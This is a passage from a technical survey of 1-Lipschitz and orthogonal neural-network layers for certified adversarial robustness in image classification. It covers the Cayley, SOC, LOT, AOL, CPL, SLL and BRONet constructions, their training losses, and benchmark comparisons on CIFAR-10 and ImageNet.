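Q = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]],

a rotation of about 53 degrees. It moves the point (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is also at distance 1 from the origin. For a = 1 the rotation is 90 degrees. As a grows, the angle approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it. In general, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

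Applying this to the full matrix of a convolution would mean inverting a matrix with 65,536 rows in the example above. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, avoid that inversion by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the edges multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a separate small matrix. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these small matrices is unitary, the equivalent of orthogonal for complex numbers. In the two-weight example, the constant signal was the lowest frequency, scaled by 1.41, and the alternating signal was the highest, scaled by 0.

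The layer works as follows:

1. It pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and takes the Fourier transform of both.
2. At each frequency, it subtracts from the kernel's matrix its conjugate transpose, which gives the complex equivalent of a skew-symmetric matrix.
3. It applies the Cayley transform to this matrix and multiplies the image's channel values at that frequency by the result.
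4. It transforms everything back.

With 64 channels and a 32-by-32 image, this requires inverting 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64. The intermediate steps use complex numbers, but the output is real.

The method has no truncation error. In 32-bit arithmetic, Trockman and Kolter measured ratios of output length to input length between 0.99999 and 1.00001. After training, one can store the transformed matrices and skip the inversions. But the resulting kernel generally covers the whole image, so applying it as an ordinary convolution would be too slow. Brau and colleagues therefore count one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per layer in every forward pass, even after training.

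Training time depends on the shape of the network, because the number of inversions in a Cayley layer grows with the number of pixels. On the larger of the two networks that Li and colleagues used for classification, an epoch took 9 seconds with Cayley layers and 21 with BCOP. When every layer was made three times as wide, Cayley took 32 seconds and BCOP took 136. BCOP was faster on a wide residual network, which applies many channels to large images. It took 109 seconds there, compared with 211 for Cayley and 48 for ordinary convolutions.

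### SOC: exponentiating a convolution

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), the layer of Singla and Feizi, replaces the Cayley transform by the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

If A is skew-symmetric, exp(−A) is both the transpose and the inverse of exp(A), so exp(A) is orthogonal. For the 2-by-2 matrix above, the exponential is a clockwise rotation by a radians, or about 29 degrees for a = ½.

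To use this for a convolution, one needs a kernel whose full matrix is skew-symmetric. Singla and Feizi prove that every such kernel has the form L = M − M′. Here M is any kernel with odd side lengths, and M′ is M turned upside down and left to right, with the input and output channels exchanged. In one dimension with one channel, the kernel (5, 2, 1) gives (5, 2, 1) − (1, 2, 5) = (4, 0, −4). The layer then adds up repeated convolutions of the input X:

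X + L⋆X + L⋆L⋆X/2! + L⋆L⋆L⋆X/3! + …

Computing the series takes only ordinary convolutions, without inversions or Fourier transforms. But the series has to be truncated, and a truncated sum is not exactly orthogonal. In the 2-by-2 example with a = ½, the sum of the first three terms lengthens every vector by 0.8%, and the sum of the first six by 0.002%. Truncation can therefore push the Lipschitz constant slightly above 1, which stopping early in BCOP cannot do.

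Singla and Feizi bound the error. If J is the full matrix of the convolution with L, the first k terms differ from the exponential by at most

‖J‖ᵏ / k!

in spectral norm. They scale L so that ‖J‖ is at most 1.8, using a proved upper bound on the norm. With 12 terms, the error is then at most 0.0000024. Over 20 such layers the Lipschitz constant could exceed 1 by at most about 0.00005, and a strict certificate would divide the margin by this slightly larger constant.

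Scaling L also limits how far a layer can rotate its input. Singla and Feizi show that any orthogonal matrix that is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is also the exponential of one with norm at most π. With the norm limited to 1.8, a single layer cannot rotate any direction by more than 103 degrees.

SOC can use zero padding, although Li and colleagues proved that a single orthogonal convolution with a kernel larger than one pixel cannot. These results are compatible because SOC applies several convolutions and pads the image again before each one. The combined operation acts differently near the edges of the image than in the middle, so it is not a single convolution.

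This also means that no single stored kernel can replace the layer after training. With 12 terms, every forward pass needs 11 convolutions, since the first term is the input itself. Even away from the edges, combining 11 convolutions with a 3-by-3 kernel into one takes a 23-by-23 kernel. That kernel has 529 positions, compared with 99 in total for the separate kernels. Of the methods that build a convolution kernel, only SOC does not allow caching, according to Brau and colleagues.

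### LOT and later layers

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) returns to the Fourier approach. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, start from an unconstrained kernel V and, at each frequency, compute

W = (VV*)^(−1/2) V,

where V* is the conjugate transpose. This formula keeps the directions in which V acts but sets all its singular values to 1. If V only stretches one coordinate by 3 and halves another, W is the identity. Multiplying V by a constant leaves W unchanged, whereas with SOC a smaller kernel gives a layer closer to the identity. LOT can also represent every orthogonal kernel, because an orthogonal V is its own result. SOC cannot represent reflections, for example.

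The layer computes the inverse square root by Newton's iteration, which uses only matrix products and converges quickly, though the result is only approximate after a finite number of steps. Xu and colleagues found the iteration sometimes unstable in 32-bit arithmetic, so after training they run it once in 64-bit arithmetic and store the result. A forward pass then needs only the Fourier transforms on top of the work of an ordinary convolution, and evaluation took about a third as long as with the methods they compared against. Training is slow and uses extra memory because the iteration runs at every step.

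In 2025, Boissin and colleagues extended BCOP to strided, dilated and grouped convolutions, which earlier orthogonal layers supported poorly. Other work replaced the exact construction with nearly orthogonal layers that take less compute, or built orthogonal matrices from block reflectors.

### The original CIFAR-10 experiments

Certified accuracies here use the ℓ2 benchmark radius of 36/255 unless stated otherwise. Li and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. To obtain large margins, they used a hinge loss, which penalizes any example whose correct score does not lead every other score by at least 0.707, the margin that certifies a radius of 0.5. With BCOP, the network reached 72.16% clean and 58.26% certified accuracy. The best earlier deterministic result they cite, by Wong and colleagues, was 51.96% certified accuracy, and a fully connected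 network with orthogonal weights reached 49.97%. The strongest gradient attack they tried reduced the BCOP network's accuracy to 64.12%, so its true robust accuracy was at most about six points above the certified figure.

They also tested whether training the convolutions improved accuracy, since the fully connected layers might have been doing all the learning. When they froze the convolutions at their random starting values, certified accuracy fell to 27.47%.

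Trockman and Kolter repeated the comparison on the same network with a new training schedule. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Convolution | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 59.16 |
| BCOP | 75.11 | 58.29 |
| RKO (flattened kernel) | 74.47 | 57.50 |
| Spectral normalization | 71.69 | 55.71 |

The new schedule raised BCOP's clean accuracy by three points, more than the difference between any two of the first three methods. Cayley layers did best, but RKO, which is not orthogonal, was only 1.7 points behind in certified accuracy. Reducing the whole network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.85 raised Cayley's certified accuracy to 59.99% but lowered its clean accuracy by one point. Trockman and Kolter were surprised by how similarly the best methods performed after such rescaling. They suggested that control over the Lipschitz constant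 might matter more than orthogonality, and that the advantage of preserving gradients might appear only in deeper networks.

Singla and Feizi report that SOC's advantage over BCOP was larger in deeper networks. In a 20-layer network, SOC improved clean accuracy by 2.82 points and certified accuracy by 3.91 points, and took 54.6% less time to train. In networks of 30 layers or more, both accuracy gains were at least 10 points. BCOP is also designed to preserve gradients, so this comparison shows that orthogonal layers differ in how well they train at depth, not that orthogonality alone is sufficient. For 40-layer networks, Xu and colleagues later raised the best certified accuracy from 59.04% to 63.50%. At the larger radius of 108/255, adding unlabelled images to the training data raised it from 36.04% to 42.39%.

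Depth alone did not bring large gains. Xu and colleagues give 59.04% as the previous best for 40 layers, which is no higher than what the Cayley layer reached with seven. A version of the seven-layer network three times as wide reached 61.13%. Orthogonal convolutions also reduced clean accuracy. In a small residual network that Trockman and Kolter trained without aiming for certificates, replacing the Cayley convolutions with ordinary ones raised clean accuracy from 81.70% to 89.22%.

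## Cheaper ℓ2 layers: AOL, CPL, SLL and their measured costs

An ℓ2 certificate only requires that no layer increases the ℓ2 norm of a change to its input. Orthogonal layers preserve this norm exactly, and enforcing this takes much of their training time. Several later methods drop exact preservation and guarantee only a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

### AOL: rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, start from an unconstrained weight matrix W and rescale its columns. Their AOL layer (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) computes WDx + b, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

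Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of columns i and j, so the factor for a column depends on its squared length and its dot products with the other columns.

To see that WD is 1-Lipschitz, take any vector v of length 1 and write z = Dv and M = WᵀW. Then

‖WDv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|(zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) zᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

The first inequality holds because 2ab is at most a² + b², and the equality after it holds because M is symmetric. In the last step, zᵢ² is vᵢ² divided by the sum of row i, so the row sums cancel. (A column of zeros gets the factor 0.)

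For example, let W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Then WᵀW = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], both row sums are 9, and both columns get the factor 1/3. The result is

WD = [[2/3, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3]],

which leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged but shrinks (1, −1) to a third of its length. The shrinkage comes from the overlap between the columns. If W = [[3, 0], [0, ½]], the columns are perpendicular, the row sums are 9 and ¼, and the factors are 1/3 and 2. WD is then the identity. Spectral normalization would divide the whole matrix by 3 and shrink the second coordinate to a sixth.

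Overlapping columns reduce the range of the outputs, which makes large margins harder to reach, so training favours matrices with nearly perpendicular columns. Prach and Lampert checked this on a trained convolution whose full matrix is J. Most diagonal entries of JᵀJ were close to 1 and most others close to 0, as for an orthogonal matrix. They also use the identity map to initialize layers whose input and output have the same size.

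For a convolution, convolving the kernel with itself gives all the entries of JᵀJ. The amount of computation needed for the row sums therefore depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, but not on the image size. Each input channel gets one factor, and zero padding is allowed. After training, the factors can be merged into the kernel, so the layer runs as fast as an ordinary convolution.

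The formula alone doesn't make a convolution orthogonal. For the two-weight kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) from the previous section, the self-convolution is (½, 1, ½), which sums to 2. AOL therefore divides the kernel by √2, but the convolution still maps the alternating signal to zero.

### CPL, SLL and Sandwich: building in the activation

The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, subtracts a correction from its input:

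x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and σ is a nondecreasing activation with slope at most 1, usually ReLU. This is the residual layer that Murari and colleagues later studied, with the largest step size they allow.

The proof compares two inputs that differ by Δ. Let u = WΔ be the difference before the activation and s the difference after it. Each sᵢ has the same sign as uᵢ and is no larger in size, so sᵢuᵢ ≥ sᵢ², and therefore s·u ≥ ‖s‖². With τ = 2/‖W‖², the squared distance between the outputs is

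‖Δ − τWᵀs‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2τ s·u + τ²‖Wᵀs‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖s‖² = ‖Δ‖².

The last bracket is zero for this τ, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single feature, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, so it preserves the gradient.

CPL needs ‖W‖, which implementations estimate by the power method, multiplying a vector repeatedly by W and Wᵀ until its direction settles. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector. But the estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, as Brau and colleagues point out, so stopping early can make τ slightly larger than the proof allows.

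SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, replaces this estimate with AOL's formula. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, set out to bring orthogonal layers, CPL and AOL under one theory. In its simplest form, their layer is

x ↦ x − 2WᵀD²σ(Wx + b),

where D comes from applying AOL's formula to Wᵀ. The CPL proof carries over because WᵀD has norm at most 1. The published version includes another trainable diagonal matrix, Q, but the technical appendix to a 2024 comparison observes that Q adds no flexibility, since the other parameters can absorb it.

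SLL gives each feature its own step size, while CPL uses the same step size for all features. If W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and b = 0, SLL with ReLU maps (x₁, x₂) to (−|x₁|, −|x₂|) and preserves the gradient's magnitude in both coordinates. CPL also maps x₁ to −|x₁|, but it maps x₂ to x₂ − ½ReLU(x₂), which halves the gradient for positive x₂.

The Sandwich layer, by Wang and Manchester (2023), places the activation between two matrices:

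x ↦ √2 Aᵀ ReLU(√2 Bx + b).

An extended Cayley transform produces A and B together. In one dimension, where a and b now stand for the two weights, it guarantees a² + b² = 1, so the slope 2ab never exceeds 1. The convolutional version needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms per layer.

### The offset and temperature in the loss

A 1-Lipschitz network is robust only if training gives it large margins. Prach and Lampert adapt the cross-entropy loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues for this purpose. They subtract an offset u from the correct class's score, divide all the scores by a temperature t, apply the usual softmax and cross-entropy, and multiply the result by t. With two classes, if the correct score leads by m, the loss is

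t · log(1 + exp((u − m)/t)).

The size of its slope, 1/(1 + exp((m − u)/t)), shows how much training gains from a larger lead. It is close to 1 when m is well below u, ½ at m = u, and close to 0 when m is well above u. The temperature t sets how gradual this change is.

Prach and Lampert use u = √2, the margin that certifies a radius of 1, and t = 1/4. The slope is then 0.97 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.09 at a margin of 2. Training therefore keeps widening margins that already certify the usual benchmark radius of 36/255, which requires a margin of only 0.2. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of their smallest network on CIFAR-10 with other offsets u and t kept in proportion to u.

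| Radius matching the offset | Temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

With the smallest offset, the slope of the loss at a margin of 0.2 is below 0.001, so widening margins beyond that point barely reduces the loss. Larger offsets raise certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy, because widening some margins makes the network misclassify some inputs that it would otherwise classify correctly by a small margin.

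In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note that dividing the scores by the temperature t has the same effect as training a network with Lipschitz constant 1/t. Rescaling a trained network leaves every certified radius unchanged, but rescaling during training changes what the network learns. On CIFAR-10, their network with a constant of 1 reached 63.1% clean and 55.9% certified accuracy at 36/255. With a constant of 4, which corresponds to Prach and Lampert's temperature, it reached 78.2% and 62.1%. With a constant of 32, clean accuracy rose to 86.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 30.8%.

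The loss largely explains AOL's unusual results on CIFAR-10. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares ten networks trained without generated images. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy, 71.6%, but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%. The smaller version of the paper's new architecture reaches 81.5% clean accuracy but 45.9% at that radius. A large CPL network, which Meunier and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy, has 78.5% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 64.4% at 36/255 and 33.0% at 108/255. These numbers are close to those of the small AOL network in the second row of the table, so changing the offset and temperature in AOL's loss is enough to give it almost the same accuracies as CPL.

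AOL's lead at 108/255 also depends on which figure for SLL is correct. Hu and colleagues list 47.1% for the largest SLL network, but the 2024 appendix lists 51.3%, which would put SLL ahead. Both list a clean accuracy of 73.3%, so they probably describe the same network, but neither explains why the figures at 108/255 differ.

### Seven layers with equal training time

Published results for these layers came from networks of very different sizes. Hu and colleagues list 236 million parameters for the CPL network and 21 million for the Cayley network. Meunier and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test their layer in the same architecture as SOC and Cayley. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) therefore tested AOL, CPL, SLL, BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT in one architecture, with the same loss and optimizer.

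Their network has 27 layers and MaxMin activations, which they also placed between CPL and SLL layers because this worked better. They trained it in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 and 24 hours. They chose the number of epochs (passes through the training data) to fit each time limit, based on how long each layer type took per epoch on an A100 graphics card. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random trials of two hours each. They used AOL's loss with t = 1/4 and an offset of about 0.40, twice the margin needed at 36/255.

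The table's times are for the second-largest model size, which has about 25 million parameters for most layer types. They are based on the number of epochs that fit into two hours, with batches of 256 images. The last three columns give CIFAR-10 certified accuracy (%) at radius 36/255 for the best model size under each budget.

| Layer | Seconds per epoch | Seconds per batch | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
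|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 14 | 0.07 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| AOL | 20 | 0.10 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| SLL | 20 | 0.10 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| SOC | 36 | 0.18 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| BCOP | 77 | 0.39 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | 103 | 0.53 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| LOT | 655 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |

CPL performed best with two hours of training, and SOC performed best with ten or more. LOT did well despite its slow training, but only in the two smallest sizes, where an epoch took 32 and 106 seconds. When training time was fixed, a larger network was not always better, because it completed fewer epochs. The largest SLL network certified 38.9% after two hours, compared with 62.3% after 24.

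The best layer also depended on the dataset. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, while Imagenette has ten easily distinguished classes and images of 256 by 256 pixels. The table lists the best layer in each case and its certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

| Dataset | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL, 61.6 | SOC, 66.0 | SOC, 66.3 |
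| CIFAR-100 | CPL, 29.8 | SOC, 33.5 | SOC, 34.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LOT, 18.2 | LOT, 21.6 | LOT, 21.9 |
| Imagenette | CPL, 73.5 | CPL, 80.3 | CPL, 82.4 |

AOL did better on the harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet, reaching 21.0% after 24 hours, less than a point behind LOT. On Imagenette, CPL, BCOP and AOL ranked highest after 24 hours. All three use a kernel that makes the convolution 1-Lipschitz directly, and Prach and colleagues suggest that this suits large images. However, a radius of 36/255 is tiny for such images, so the Imagenette results are weak evidence of robustness to larger attacks.

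### Where the time and memory go

Every layer has to process the images, and most also have to transform their weights at each training step. The computation for AOL's weight transformation grows with the cube of the number of channels but doesn't depend on batch size or image size. In the first block of the 25-million-parameter network, which has 64 channels and 32-by-32 images, the transformation takes about 0.2% as much computation as the convolution, counting only the leading terms. In the last block of 3-by-3 convolutions, which has 512 channels but only 4 by 4 positions, it takes slightly more than the convolution. This is why AOL and SLL are nearly as fast as ordinary convolutions in small networks but slow down in large ones. For the largest size, an AOL epoch took 87 seconds and a CPL epoch took 37.

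Memory differs even more between the layers. Training stores intermediate results for the backward pass, including those from the weight transformation. For a layer in the same first block, the formulas of Prach and colleagues give roughly 0.2 million stored values for AOL's transformation, 6 million for Cayley's and 168 million for LOT's. A smaller batch does not reduce these counts. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. It did fit when LOT used two Newton steps instead of ten, but its accuracy was then too low to be competitive.

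SOC's weight transformation takes little compute, but SOC stores the result of each of the five convolutions it uses in training. CPL and SLL need about three times as much memory for the images as an ordinary convolution, while AOL and BCOP need no more than an ordinary one.

At inference, AOL and BCOP need one ordinary convolution per layer, CPL and SLL need two, and SOC needs more. In the measurements, Cayley layers with stored weights ran as fast as CPL and about twice as fast as LOT.

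Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast. However, one CPL network failed numerically on CIFAR-100 in both the 10-hour and 24-hour runs and ended at 1% accuracy, which is chance level.

### What the comparison explains

Trockman and Kolter suggested that preserving gradients might help only in deeper networks. At 27 layers, Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients with CPL, SLL or AOL, and CPL outperformed three of the four orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10 under every budget.

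One hypothesis is that a layer works well if it can easily represent the identity. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this at almost any point in training. Each divides by an upper bound or estimate of a norm, and the layer approaches the identity when that bound is loose. AOL and LOT start close to the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. Alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity seems to make the outputs for different images more alike, which leaves smaller margins.

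This explanation fits the average ranking better than the individual results. After 24 hours, LOT beat SLL on all three datasets with small images, and on Tiny ImageNet SLL also fell behind AOL and Cayley. Some of the differences may come from the learning rates. After two hours on CIFAR-10, the 25-million-parameter SOC network scored 7.1 points higher than the next smaller one, but the random search had given it a learning rate more than three times as high.

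The comparison left out Sandwich because its gradients vanished. In a test on the smallest network, the gradient shrank from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. The problem may be specific to the architecture used in the comparison, since Hu and colleagues list good results for Sandwich elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2%.

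Prach and colleagues also excluded the ECO method after testing whether its layers were 1-Lipschitz. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase the variance of a batch (the average squared distance of its points from their mean). With the published ECO code, the variance rose from one layer to the next, so the layers were not 1-Lipschitz in this architecture.

### Later results with more data

The differences between layers are smaller in newer experiments. Hu and colleagues list results for seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, all using extra training images generated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranges from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranges from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley, the weakest layer in the 24-hour CIFAR-10 comparison, reaches 77.7% certified accuracy, ahead of SLL at 76.8%.

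AOL is not on this list, but all seven methods exceed its 49.0% at 108/255, with results between 52.2% and 54.5%, and they have higher clean accuracy. The networks are also larger than most of those in the 2024 comparison, so the gain does not come from data alone. But data has a large effect. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, more than the gap between CPL and AOL after a day of training.

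## ℓ2 networks on ImageNet: LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt

Most of the ℓ2 experiments described so far used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet photographs are usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels and belong to 1,000 classes. Orthogonal layers work at this size in principle, but *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cayley, BCOP and SOC networks do not easily fit into memory. The paper's network, LiResNet, gave the first deterministic ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet, two years after DSSN gave deterministic ℓ1 certificates there. BRONet and LipNeXt later improved on LiResNet's accuracy.

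### LiResNet: a residual block with a tighter bound

Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but they loosen the Lipschitz bound. A conventional residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g is K-Lipschitz, the block is at most (1 + K)-Lipschitz. The block reaches this bound only if g can stretch a change in its input by the factor K without rotating it, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Suppose g rotates every input by 90 degrees and preserves its length. The block then multiplies lengths by √2, but the bound is 2. Over 12 such blocks, the bound is 64 times too large.

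LiResNet removes the activation from inside the block. Its linear residual block computes

x + Conv(x),

which is itself a single convolution. To get its kernel, one adds 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. The power method can then estimate the largest singular value of the whole block, and there is no need to add two separate bounds. A MaxMin activation follows each block.

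The block is no more expressive than an ordinary convolution, but it is easier to train in deep networks. Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of block in networks with 256 channels. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, in per cent.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Conventional residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
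| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

LiResNet was the only one to benefit from depth. It reached 66.9% with 36 blocks, only 1.4 points more than with six.

Attention, the main component of transformers, is not Lipschitz, so these networks cannot use it directly. Hu and colleagues tried replacements with a known Lipschitz constant, but the best reached only 63.3%.

### The abstention class and the EMMA loss

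LiResNet's layers are not 1-Lipschitz by design. Training controls their constants with GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues that includes the product bound in the training objective. At each step, the power method estimates the constant of every layer. GloRo then applies the finer margin rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the predicted class j and a rival i by

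Kⱼᵢ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ · K.

where K is the product bound for all layers before the last, and wⱼ and wᵢ are the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. GloRo uses this bound to define an extra class, written ⊥, with the score

f⊥(x) = maxᵢ≠ⱼ (fᵢ(x) + εKⱼᵢ).

This is an upper limit on any rival's score after an input change of size ε, if class j's score stays fixed. The network returns class j if that class's score is at least f⊥, and otherwise abstains. With the earlier scores of 2.1 for cat, 1.3 for dog and −0.4 for truck, and ε = 36/255, a constant of 4 for every gap gives f⊥ = 1.3 + 0.56 = 1.86, so the network certifies "cat". A constant of 6 gives f⊥ = 2.15, which is above cat's 2.1, so the network abstains.

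During training, ⊥ competes with the real classes in the loss. A large Lipschitz constant raises the score of ⊥, so gradient descent reduces the constants and widens the margins.

The maximum in the formula causes problems when there are many classes, because each training step pushes down only the most threatening rival class, and another may then take its place. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the most threatening class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the training images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

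EMMA (efficient margin maximization) therefore acts on all rivals at once. For an image of class y, the loss is

−log( exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢK_yi) ),

where εᵢ is the radius currently certified against class i, (f_y − fᵢ)/K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε. The added term is zero for the correct class. The effect on a rival depends on its score:

- If the rival is ahead of the correct class, εᵢ is 0 and its score stays as it is, as in ordinary cross-entropy.
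- If a change of size ε might let the rival catch up, the added term raises its score to an exact tie.
- If the rival is out of reach, it gets the full εK_yi and still scores lower than the correct class.

With the constant of 6 from the example, the dog score rises to 2.1 and the truck score to 0.45. Training holds εᵢ fixed when computing gradients. Otherwise fᵢ would cancel out in a tie, and the loss would no longer push the rival's score down.

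Compared with the best earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and at least 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet. But large numbers of classes remain a problem. When Hu and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet at radius 1, going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10% and the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30% each.

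For full ImageNet, LiResNet divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and processes them with 12 blocks of 588 channels. It reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

### Dense layers and generated images

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, set out to give LiResNet more capacity, meaning the ability to fit varied data. More blocks and channels had stopped helping, so they added eight dense layers, which connect every input to every output, before the classification layer. They then made these layers orthogonal with the Cholesky decomposition. This method starts from an unconstrained square matrix V, finds the lower triangular matrix L for which VVᵀ = LLᵀ, and uses W = L⁻¹V. Then

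WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I.

This method gives the same result as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which makes vectors perpendicular one after another. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32 seconds with it, 38 with the Cayley transform and 51 with the matrix exponential. The convolutions still relied on GloRo, because orthogonalizing them would have required Fourier transforms of large feature maps.

Training also used images generated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the original LiResNet reached 70.0% certified accuracy with such images. Adding the dense layers raised this to 73.4%, orthogonalizing the dense part of the network to 75.6%, and a better way of using generated images to 78.1%. Later papers call the improved network LiResNet++. On ImageNet, with two million generated images, it reached 49.0% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy.

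The better procedure used a newer generator, removed the 20% of images with the most doubtful labels, and put three generated images in each batch for every real one. To find doubtful labels, Hu and colleagues used a classifier that others had pre-trained on 940 million photographs, so the procedure depends partly on outside data. Removing these images added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

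### BRONet: reflections instead of iterations

BRONet makes most of the convolutions orthogonal as well. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from a matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m, and compute

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is a projector onto the space that the columns of V span, so P = Pᵀ = P². Therefore

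WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

Geometrically, W is a reflection. It reverses every vector in that space and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), then

W = [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]],

which sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and keeps (2, −1) where it is.

The formula requires inverting one n-by-n matrix, which takes a fixed number of operations. SOC instead truncates an infinite series, and LOT stops Newton's iteration after finitely many steps. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iteration could fail to produce an orthogonal matrix from randomly initialized weights, even after 50 steps.

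In exchange, a single layer can represent only reflections. One layer cannot produce the 53-degree rotation from the Cayley example, but two reflections in a row can. If V were square and invertible, W would always be −I, so n must stay below m. On CIFAR-100, raising n from an eighth of m to three quarters changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than half a percentage point but roughly doubled the training time.

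For convolutions, the block reflector method applies the formula separately at each frequency, as the Cayley layer does. In a ten-layer test network, a training epoch took about a fifth as long as with LOT and 21% longer than with SOC. At test time, SOC took nearly eight times as long as the block reflector.

Only some of BRONet's layers are orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that training went better if they kept GloRo-style control on the input layer. On ImageNet, they also kept it on six of the 14 convolutional layers in the backbone, the main stack of blocks.

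### The logit-annealing loss

Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They keep the offset ξ and temperature T of AOL's loss and multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident:

−T(1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class after the offset and temperature are applied. The defaults are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the slope of this loss is 0.75 at a margin of 1, close to the 0.79 it would have without the extra factor. At a margin of 2, the slope is 0.07 instead of 0.5. Training therefore stops widening large margins much earlier and concentrates on images with small ones.

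The motivation is that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the training loss that rises as the network's complexity falls, but the bound is too weak to explain their results. Their limit on complexity is the average length of the input vectors divided by the target margin, and CIFAR-10 images have ℓ2 lengths well above 10. The bound is therefore uninformative for target margins below about 20, while no margin in their trained networks exceeded 2.

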